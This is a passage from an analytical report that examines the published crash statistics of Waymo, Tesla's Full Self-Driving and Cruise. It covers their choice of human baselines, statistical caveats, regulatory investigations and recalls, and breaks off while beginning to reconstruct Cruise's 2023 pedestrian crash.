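Waymo publishes percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided. The counts below follow from these figures, and the intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation. The counts include crashes that were entirely another driver's fault.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
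| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

A fleet with the human crash rate would average 58 crashes and would almost never have as few as three. However, these intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not for errors in the human baseline.

The improvement also varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. It had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 169, a reduction of only 48%. Other drivers probably caused most of these by running into a Waymo car, since the insurance industry's research institute found that Waymo's cars rarely hit the vehicle ahead.

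In a blog post of September 2026, Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That figure is the difference between 1,024 and 183 crashes. Waymo says "at least" because some crashes injure more than one person, but 841 is a central estimate. Chance variation alone would give a range of about 810 to 870, and the choice of baseline affects the estimate far more.

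### How Waymo builds the human baseline

Waymo calculates the human rate in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, both cars' miles are in the total, so both cars belong in the count. Nationally this gives 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, compared with 1.9 crashes.
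3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Dense districts generally have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.
4. For injury crashes, it adds an allowance for those that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of the total.

The second step almost doubles the baseline, but it is correct. The fourth is also reasonable, because Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury, while human drivers often report nothing. Without the fourth step, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, and the number of crashes avoided would be about 510 instead of 841. The 32% under-reporting figure is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the rate may differ between cities. Waymo does not adjust for under-reporting of airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes those two comparisons less favourable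 to its cars.

San Francisco also has a large effect on the total. Waymo's human-driver baseline there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. The city accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. In the other four areas combined, the reduction in injury crashes is about 73%.

The baseline does not account for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. It includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. Waymo says it uses all drivers to measure its effect on traffic as it is now. Streetsblog USA (2026) argues that the human driver is far too low a bar. A comparison with professional drivers would be stricter. Waymo says that no public data allow such a comparison across a wide range of crashes, but *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*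 (2024) used Uber drivers as a baseline for overall crash rates in San Francisco.

Robotaxis often drive empty, which complicates injury comparisons with human drivers because an empty car can't injure its own passengers, however well or badly it drives. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares crashes from several driverless operators, mostly Waymo, with police-reported human crashes. Nobody was inside the self-driving car in 52% of the driverless crashes. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human crashes, 44% of the driverless crashes with people in the self-driving car, and 14% of those with the car empty. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity.

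Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is on board. The reduction in airbag deployments is also 82%, which supports this reply. As a rough check, if all driverless crashes caused injuries as often as those with people on board, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 72%. It would fall to about 59% if the allowance for unreported crashes were also removed. Making both corrections is probably too strict, and the reduction is still large.

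### Who has checked the figures

Waymo's researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed studies. Scanlon and colleagues (2024) estimated crash rates for human drivers to use as baselines. Kusano and colleagues (2024) compared 7.1 million miles of Waymo driving with those baselines and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Kusano and colleagues (2025) covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo's summary of that paper reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. Peer reviewers assess the methods but do not normally audit a company's data. Waymo publishes its mileage and the federal report number of each crash it counts, so outsiders can check more of the evidence than peer reviewers normally do.

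The insurance studies instead use third-party claims, which are demands for payment made by someone other than the policyholder and so depend partly on who was to blame. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) at the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims. Having no bodily-injury claims over that distance is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8 per million miles, so the result does not establish Waymo's statement that its cars "completely eliminated" them.

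A later Swiss Re study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that the reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, when compared with drivers of the newest cars. Newer vehicles alone are therefore unlikely to explain Waymo's advantage. The studies are not fully independent of Waymo, since three of the first study's six authors also wrote some of Waymo's own crash research.

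The most independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded non-profit. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the operators' crash descriptions, judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and compared Waymo's rate of such crashes with the human rate of police-reported crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for crashes with injuries.

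| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes | Waymo: injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

The two columns measure different outcomes over different periods, so they need not match. IIHS's sample in Austin was small. Streetsblog USA suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. The gap in San Francisco is still a reason for caution about Waymo's total, because the city contributes more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers.

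IIHS also depended on the company for the mileage and the crash descriptions. In Jang's study, a language model that read operators' crash descriptions identified the self-driving car as the striking vehicle in only seven of 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. A human reader might also pick up the operators' framing. When Jang used the points of contact instead, self-driving cars were still the striking vehicle in only about one in nine of the more serious rear-end crashes.

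### Software updates and new cities

The 3/λ rule assumes a constant crash rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software and now runs two generations of its driving system. If an update had made the cars as dangerous as human drivers for the last 20 million of their 271.3 million miles, they would probably have had about four more serious crashes. The overall reduction would have fallen only from 95% to 88%, and few readers would have noticed a problem.

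Waymo responds that safety researchers often pool versions of a technology, and that recent miles make up a larger share of the total because the fleet has grown. The total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so more than a third of the mid-2026 total was driven in the first half of that year. At that pace, the fleet covers the 14 million miles needed for a basic check on serious crashes in about four weeks. Waymo could therefore compare each major release with the human baseline if it published results by release. To make the same comparison for deaths, it would have to leave the system unchanged for about a year and a half.

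New cities raise a similar difficulty. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about two such crashes on average and a 15% chance of having none.

The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report of a crash in Atlanta in October 2026. A speeding car struck another vehicle and then hit a Waymo car that had stopped for it. Two people in the speeding car alleged serious injuries. If the police report confirms them, Atlanta's figure will no longer be 100%, even though the Waymo car did not cause the crash.

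Waymo now operates in 15 cities, but its published crash comparison covers only five areas and excludes freeways. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The crash record is strong evidence of safety on those roads, but much weaker evidence for a snowy city where the fleet has not yet driven.

### What the record shows about deaths

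Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, so it does not report them separately. It counts them together with serious-injury crashes, and has had three crashes in that combined category. The count excludes crashes for which Waymo has not yet obtained a police report. At RAND's rate for human drivers, the same distance would lead to about three deaths. If all three of Waymo's crashes were fatal, its record would show no improvement over human drivers, and if none was, the record would still fall just short of 95% confidence that its cars are no worse.

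This comparison is rough because RAND counts people killed on all American roads, while Waymo counts its own cars in crashes on city streets. A better baseline could move the result in either direction, but critics are right that Waymo has not proved its cars cause fewer deaths.

Indirect evidence suggests that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. They have had about one-twentieth of the expected serious crashes, so they could match the human death rate only if those crashes were unusually deadly. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The test covers mistakes that people make, so it would not show new kinds of mistakes by the software.

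### The safety case and its auditors

Waymo decides whether a new release is safe enough before deploying it, using what it calls its Safety Framework rather than its crash record. Engineers assess each candidate release against acceptance criteria that cover the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. For collision avoidance, they compare it with a model of an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the hazard. This baseline is stricter than the average human driver, which partly answers the complaint that the bar is too low.

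Waymo's safety case argues that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo described the approach in a 2023 paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. Waymo divides the possible hazards into groups, sets criteria for each, and assesses both the claims and the evidence before release. After release, it uses the crash record to check whether the process worked.

Waymo has published its method and acceptance criteria, but not a complete safety case with the test results for a particular release, so readers cannot trace a hazard from requirement to test result the way they can with SMIRK. Waymo calls the safety case an "independent analysis" of its release process, but its safety page does not identify anyone outside the company who carries it out.

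The page cites one outside audit of remote assistance, in which staff give a car extra information when it meets an unusual situation. Waymo says an independent third party found the programme consistent with the industry's best practices and confirmed that the cars are autonomous. The page gives the outcome in one sentence and does not name the auditor. The audit is useful because a fleet that relied on remote staff to drive would need a different safety argument, but it does not assess the driving software.

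### Dangerous driving that causes no crash

Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Any crash rate leaves out dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. A car that passes a stopped school bus will usually hit no one, so it can do this many times without affecting the crash rate.

NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 over its vehicles' behavior around school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta schools recorded six. In one violation, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025, after updating their software.

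The violations continued after the update, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the update was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) explains that the agency kept the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations does not show that violations stopped, because a citation requires someone to see the violation and act on it.

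NHTSA's observation that most incidents followed the update is also hard to interpret, because the fleet was growing and schools and reporters were paying more attention. To judge whether the update worked, investigators would need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered, and how many they passed, before and after it. The violations after the update do show that it did not solve the problem.

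In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It suspended freeway rides and later resumed them. Eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes followed between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Around the same time, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on a freeway.

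California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) explains that Waymo filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its cars. By the end of November, its only remedy was to keep them off freeways.

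The incidents caused no collisions or injuries, as Waymo points out, but 11 incidents are too few to be reassuring. Even with no collisions among them, the chance of a collision each time a car enters a closed lane could be as high as about 24% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The incidents are also evidence against Waymo's release process, since the company had put its cars back on freeways after recalling them for much the same fault.

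The second November recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision involving a Waymo car that had been following an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before filing the recall. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, are also examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

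Crash rates provide little information about cars that stop in the wrong place. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that during a power cut in San Francisco, some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic signals and blocked the road. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, said in remarks addressed to the whole industry that it was "not acceptable" for self-driving cars to get in the way of emergency crews (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

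Waymo answers concerns about stopped cars by noting that its figures include any collision with one, but those figures leave out delays to patients when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, has asked for data on unexpected stops and their effect on emergency crews. Without such data, nobody can calculate a rate for these events or compare it with a human baseline.

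## Tesla: how its self-driving safety figures were calculated and advertised

Tesla's best-known safety figures measure a car and its driver together, whereas Waymo's crash rates cover cars with nobody at the wheel. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes, changes lanes and responds to traffic lights while the driver supervises it throughout. Tesla's executives have said that it is seven or even ten times safer than human driving. Most of that advantage disappears when Tesla's published figures are used to compare FSD with other recent Teslas.

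### From ten times to seven

The "ten" came from quarterly figures that combined FSD with Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system for highways. Teslarati's *Tesla Q2 2025 vehicle safety report* gives one crash per 6.69 million miles with this technology in use and one per 702,000 miles for American vehicles in general, a ratio of about 9.5. Tesla has made such comparisons since 2018. According to InsideEVs, the figures that year were 3.35 million and 481,000 miles, a ratio of about seven.

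In November 2025 Tesla began reporting safety figures for FSD separately from Autopilot, and for highways separately from other roads. It defined a "major collision" as one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) explains that Tesla calculated its new headline figure from 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles of FSD driving in North America. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* discusses the highway figures below, and Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* gives the figures for other roads.

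| Roads | FSD: miles per major collision | US average, as Tesla estimates it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 8.9 million | 1.5 million | 5.9 |
| Other roads | 2.9 million | 505,000 | 5.7 |
| All roads | 5.1 million | 699,000 | 7.3 |

Tesla advertised the bottom row as "7x fewer major collisions", although the ratio is below six both on highways and on other roads. The combined ratio is higher because FSD drove a larger share of its miles on highways, where crashes are rarer. The figures imply that this share was about 64% for FSD and about 42% for the baseline. If the baseline had the same mix of roads as FSD, the combined ratio would be about 5.8.

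The choice of baseline matters far more. Tesla also publishes figures for its own cars when people drive them with automatic emergency braking and similar features, which it calls active safety. On highways, these cars go 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with 8.9 million for cars using FSD, a ratio of 1.8. Koopman, who makes this calculation, adds that even this ratio would hold only if the rest of the analysis were sound.

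An update from February 2026 allows the same calculation for all roads. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) lists 5.3 million miles per major collision for FSD, 2.2 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety, and 660,000 for the US average. By these figures, FSD appears 2.4 times better than manually driven Teslas, which appear 3.3 times better than the US average. Comparing FSD directly with the US average combines the two differences into a factor of eight.

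### Airbags against tow trucks

Tesla's baseline divides the miles driven by all American vehicles by the number of vehicles in tow-away crashes, which are crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Tesla counts one of its own cars as having a major collision only if an airbag or other restraint in that car deployed. If a pickup truck breaks a small car's front wheel, the small car is towed, and no restraint deploys in either vehicle, both vehicles count in the baseline. If both were Teslas using FSD, neither would count as a major collision.

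In a Reuters investigation of May 2026, carried by Carrier Management (2026), Marco Benedetti repeated Tesla's ten-times comparison using only airbag crashes on both sides, and the ratio fell from ten to about three. Benedetti is a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan. Two other researchers checked his calculation and agreed with it. The federal data that Tesla used already recorded which crashes involved airbags, so Tesla could have made this comparison from the start.

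Other flaws remained, so Benedetti did not conclude that FSD is three times safer than the average driver. If the mismatch inflates the newer figure of 7.3 by the same factor, correcting for it would reduce that figure to a little over two.

The correction puts the average American vehicle at very roughly one airbag crash per 2.2 million miles, which is also Tesla's figure for its manually driven cars with active safety. Airbags would then deploy about as often per mile in modern Teslas as in the average vehicle, even though the average vehicle is almost nine years older. This may be partly because older vehicles have fewer airbags and because Tesla's count includes other restraints, such as seat-belt tensioners. But the result fits Koopman's observation that Teslas have unremarkable insurance records for injuries.

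### Other choices, and which way they lean

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average American vehicle. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers whom Reuters consulted said that this skews the result in Tesla's favour, because nearly all carmakers have added features such as automatic emergency braking in recent years. Tesla acknowledges the age gap and offers its pre-2014 cars, which lack those features, as a stand-in for the average vehicle. But these older Teslas went 776,000 miles between major collisions off the highway, compared with 505,000 for the US average. The difference may arise because their owners drive more carefully or live in safer places, or because of the airbag mismatch, and any of these would also make FSD look safer than it is.

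Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the last five seconds before impact. It says this allows for the time a driver needs to notice a hazard and take over. NHTSA requires a report if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. If FSD steers the car into a bad position and the driver takes over but crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. This improves FSD's record and worsens the record of manually driven Teslas. However, the 30-second window can include crashes that FSD did not influence. If Tesla published the counts for both windows, readers could see how much the choice affects the results.

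Tesla's cars report crashes automatically over a mobile connection. A violent enough crash can destroy the transmitter, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data. Police still record such crashes, so the US average includes them but FSD's count does not. Few crashes are that violent, so the effect on the total is probably small, but the missing crashes are the worst ones. When Teslas are compared with other Teslas, such crashes can be missing from both groups.

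Drivers also choose when to use FSD, and they often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic. Koopman cites reports that FSD switches itself off in sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers too. These difficult miles then count as manual driving, which favours FSD even when the comparison is with other Teslas on the same type of road.

Two of Tesla's choices make its safety figures look worse. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them, which Koopman considers good practice. Its baseline does not adjust for unreported crashes, although people probably report most crashes that need a tow truck.

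Tesla publishes no death rate for FSD because, it says, a car's automatic report does not record whether anyone died. FSD has covered enough miles to calculate a death rate, unlike Waymo. At the human death rate that RAND used, 4.4 billion miles would result in about 48 deaths, so a large reduction would be easy to detect. Koopman points out that Tesla must report deaths to NHTSA and could also use data from its own insurance business.

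### Tesla's reasons, and what its data can support

Tesla says on its website that it chose the federal database of tow-away crashes because it considers that data closest to its own definition of a major collision. It also considered two other federal databases, one of all police-reported crashes, about 72% of which cause only property damage, and one of only fatal crashes. Tesla's reason for choosing the tow-away database is reasonable, but it does not explain why Tesla used every crash in it instead of only those in which airbags deployed.

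Federal data also didn't separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does, so Tesla estimated the split from the pattern of crashes in its manually driven cars. The US averages for each road type are therefore partly based on Tesla data. Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions may raise or lower the US average. It calls the comparison within its own fleet "the most direct and statistically valid" and says the US average merely reinforces it, but the "seven" in its advertising comes from the comparison with the US average.

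Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies prepared for European regulators, contains a better comparison. It counts major collisions in North America from January to October 2025 for Teslas using FSD on the newest hardware and for manually driven Teslas with active safety.

| Type of road | FSD: major collisions | FSD: rate per million miles | Manual: rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
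| Highway | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterial (main through road) | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector (busy town street) | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local access | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |

In the raw totals, FSD drives 2.5 times as many miles per major collision as manual driving, but a larger share of its miles are on highways, where major collisions are rarer. If FSD had crashed at the manual rate on each type of road, it would have had about 753 major collisions. It had 382, so the adjusted ratio is 2.0, or between 1.8 and 2.2 allowing for chance. According to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, claimed in July 2026 that FSD drives twice as many miles between collisions as manual driving, which is far easier to defend than a claim of seven times as many.

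The five-second window probably does not explain the whole difference. FSD had 142 major collisions on highways, and it would have taken about 115 more to match manual driving.

Drivers' choices about when to use FSD are harder to rule out as an explanation for its lower crash rate. Tesla states that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, and warns against treating the results as causal. As a made-up example, suppose a fifth of manual miles are in glare, heavy rain or dense traffic, where crashes are five times as common, and drivers never use FSD in those conditions. Manual driving would then have 1.8 times FSD's crash rate even if FSD made no difference. Hardware differences could also skew the comparison, because Tesla limits the FSD figures to its newest generation of cars but describes no such limit for the manually driven ones.

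The lane-change study is more convincing because it compares cars of the same generation whose owners all have FSD. There were eight minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes with FSD, and 528 in 106 million without it. Weather and traffic could hardly explain a hundredfold difference, and cameras that cover every direction at once are a plausible cause. Some of the difference may still come from people making harder lane changes, since a driver about to miss an exit may not wait for an easy opening as FSD can.

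Tesla could measure FSD's effect on crashes more clearly by giving free trials to a random half of eligible owners and counting every crash in both halves, whether or not FSD was on at the time. Drivers' decisions about when to use FSD would no longer distort the result.

### What the data labellers saw

Even a perfect comparison of this kind would measure the safety of FSD combined with a supervising driver. Ten of the researchers told Reuters that this undermines the claim that FSD is safer than humans, because Tesla is comparing human drivers with other human drivers who have FSD to help them.

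Reuters interviewed a former Tesla self-driving engineer and nine former data labellers, who had annotated video from customers' cars to train the software. Two people described clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had not recognised pedestrians in crosswalks. Two others remembered near-misses with children. Labellers also described cars that failed to pull over for emergency vehicles, hit animals without braking or, in one case, ran into a concrete wall. Five said clips regularly showed speeding, which their superiors treated as a low priority. Seven of the nine labellers said they would not trust FSD to drive them.

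These accounts show what kinds of mistakes FSD made, but not how often it made them. Reuters did not see the videos, and labellers mostly watch clips chosen for their usefulness in training. Managers also restricted access to the footage, so individual labellers may have seen more or fewer of the worst failures than a representative sample would contain.

Screens in the labellers' office in Utah showed how far FSD drove between driver interventions. One former employee said that the number "would go up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. Tesla's crash data, however, show a 43% fall in the major-collision rate on urban collectors between 2024 and 2025. These findings can both be true because they measure different things, perhaps over different periods. The distance between interventions is the more useful measure for judging whether FSD could drive alone, but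 Tesla leaves it out of its advertised figures.

Four former employees said staff worked long hours mapping routes and training the software on particular hazards before public demonstrations. In the six months before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, its labelling staff in Utah doubled to about 300 and worked mainly on that launch. Musk has said Tesla's technology does not need such local preparation. If the employees are right, a good safety record on the prepared streets would be weak evidence that the software is safe elsewhere.

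### From earnings calls to regulators

Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, introduced the ten-times claim on an earnings call in July 2025 as a reason to expect more sales. Taneja said that FSD, at $99 a month, was like "getting a personal chauffeur". Robyn Denholm, the board chair, repeated the claim at a shareholder meeting that November. At the same meeting, Elon Musk, the chief executive, showed a chart with "85% less crashes", which is equivalent to the seven-times claim.

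Musk also told the shareholders that Tesla would look at the safety statistics and, in a month or two, essentially allow drivers to text at the wheel. By late May 2026 it had not done so. Tesla still stated in small print on its website that FSD needs active supervision, and it has often cited such warnings when sued over serious accidents.

Tesla also says FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year. The estimate assumes that a Tesla with FSD replaces every American vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that the sevenfold figure is correct.

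In December 2025 a California judge ruled that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal cited the ruling in a letter to NHTSA on 16 June 2026 (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They also called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, repeated the main criticisms from the Reuters investigation, and asked whether NHTSA had ever evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them.

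The senators suggest that Tesla may have chosen the tow-away figure deliberately, since the airbag figure was available. Tesla could therefore have avoided the error, but this does not show that the choice was deliberate. The senators also point out that NHTSA collects reports of crashes involving driver assistance but does not require manufacturers to submit the miles driven, so it cannot calculate a crash rate from these reports. Tesla also regularly asks NHTSA to withhold details of its crashes as confidential business information, which the senators say no other company does regularly.

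The senators asked for answers by 6 July. Kirkham (2026) reported in *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* that NHTSA was reviewing the letter and that Tesla had not responded to requests for comment. Reuters had asked NHTSA about Tesla's safety claims in May, and the agency referred the question to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising. The commission declined to comment and had brought no enforcement action against Tesla.

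### Faults that an average can hide

A driving system with a low average crash rate can still have a fault that makes it dangerous in particular conditions. NHTSA is investigating two possible faults of this kind in FSD.

The first investigation concerns poor visibility. FSD relies on cameras, and glare, fog or dust can obscure their view. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that covers 3.2 million cars. The agency, quoted in CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Elevates Tesla FSD Probe To Engineering Analysis*, said that in the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to detect that the cameras' view was impaired, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. In further crashes identified from Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

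The second investigation, from October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. According to the Xinhua report *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (Sina, 2026), it began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, in a fleet of 2.88 million cars. These numbers cannot give a failure rate, because nobody knows how often drivers stopped FSD from running a red light, but they justify looking for a fault. NHTSA can require a recall if it finds an unreasonable safety risk.

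In October 2026, NHTSA was also reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). The agency counted about 1,000 of these robotaxis.

Investigators do not always find the software at fault. In June 2026 a Tesla that was reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that NHTSA had begun nearly 50 special investigations of such Tesla crashes since 2016. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in July the National Transportation Safety Board confirmed the driver in Katy had overridden FSD.

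### When a safety claim makes drivers less watchful

FSD's crash rate depends on how often the system makes a dangerous mistake and how often the driver fails to correct it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that FSD makes such a mistake every 50,000 miles and an attentive driver corrects 99 out of 100. The car then crashes once every 5 million miles, close to Tesla's published figure. If the driver relaxes because of that figure and corrects only 95 out of 100, the car crashes once every million miles, more often than a manually driven Tesla with active safety, even though the software has not changed. Musk plans to consult the crash statistics before allowing drivers to text, but those statistics come from drivers who were supposed to be watching the road, and the crash rate could rise once drivers are texting.

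There is good evidence that some drivers stop paying attention. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos of people apparently asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government to ensure that nobody encourages drivers to rely too heavily on driver-assistance systems. In 2023, after an investigation into Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to improve how Autopilot checks that drivers are paying attention. NHTSA is still examining whether the changes were enough.

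Tesla's own data suggest that drivers do not over-rely on FSD. Of 513 million lane changes with FSD, only 2.5% came within seven seconds of the car warning the driver to pay attention. On highways, the cabin camera detected signs of fatigue a third as often per mile with FSD as without it. Tesla also tracked drivers' eyes in Europe and found that they checked mirrors and windows at least as often before lane changes with FSD as when driving manually. It calls this strong evidence against over-reliance.

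That conclusion is too strong. The European drivers were Tesla engineering staff trained to supervise the system, so their behavior is a poor guide to that of customers who have heard that the car is seven times safer than a human driver. The 2.5% figure amounts to about 13 million lane changes. It has no manual driving to compare it with, and it counts only the lapses that the monitoring system detected. The fatigue data come from ordinary driving in North America, but they cover fewer than 4 million miles, and tired drivers may differ from rested ones in when they choose to use FSD.

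Marketing itself could plausibly make drivers inattentive, but this is largely untested. The videos show that some drivers misuse the system, but they don't show how common misuse is or what those drivers believed about the system. Researchers could test the effect of marketing by showing some new owners the seven-times claim and others only the warning to supervise, then comparing how long each group looks away from the road.

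## Cruise: what regulators were and were not told about a crash

Anyone who looked up Tesla's sources could find the flaws in its safety figures, but a fact that a company leaves out is harder to notice. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, the robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), hit an injured pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. The next day, Cruise briefed its main regulators about the crash without mentioning the dragging.

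### "Humans are terrible drivers"

That was the headline of a full-page newspaper advertisement that Cruise ran in July 2023. It appeared shortly before a California hearing on whether Cruise and Waymo could expand their services (TimesNews, 2023). The advertisement described Cruise's cars as "designed to save lives". Posky's *Cruise Ad Insults Human Drivers, Gets Criticized* reports that Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, and a road-safety group accused GM of overselling an untested product.

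To support its claims, Cruise reported that over its first million driverless miles, nearly all in San Francisco, its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers would have had. Less than a week before the crash, it raised this figure to 65% in a press release, *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*. The increase came from a new human baseline, not from better driving. In the same release, Cruise claimed 94% fewer collisions in which its car was the "primary contributor" and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

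The baseline was in some ways better than Tesla's. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) and Virginia Tech recorded 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018. Instruments in the cars also detected crashes that nobody reported to the police, which national data leave out (UMTRI, *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks*, 2023). The researchers estimated 64.9 crashes per million miles.

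The comparison still depended heavily on Cruise's own judgement. A 65% reduction implies that Cruise counted about 23 collisions, although it listed 36. It left out those it thought a human driver would not have reported. This is reasonable in principle, because its sensors can detect the tap of a hand, but counting all 36 would have given a reduction of 45%. Cruise also decided when its car was the primary contributor. For human drivers, Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* assumes they were the primary contributor in 50% of collisions. The 74% figure is based on about three collisions, so the uncertainty from chance alone runs from 25% to 95%.

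GM was also involved in the research. One of its subsidiaries owned most of the ride-hail cars, and Cruise built the statistical model that combined the two universities' data. But even a perfect study of this kind would have measured how often cars crash, so it would not have captured the worst failure on 2 October, which came after the impact.

### The crash, second by second

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of Exponent's analysis with a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. A woman walked into a crosswalk against the signal, passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a Nissan with a human driver was approaching.

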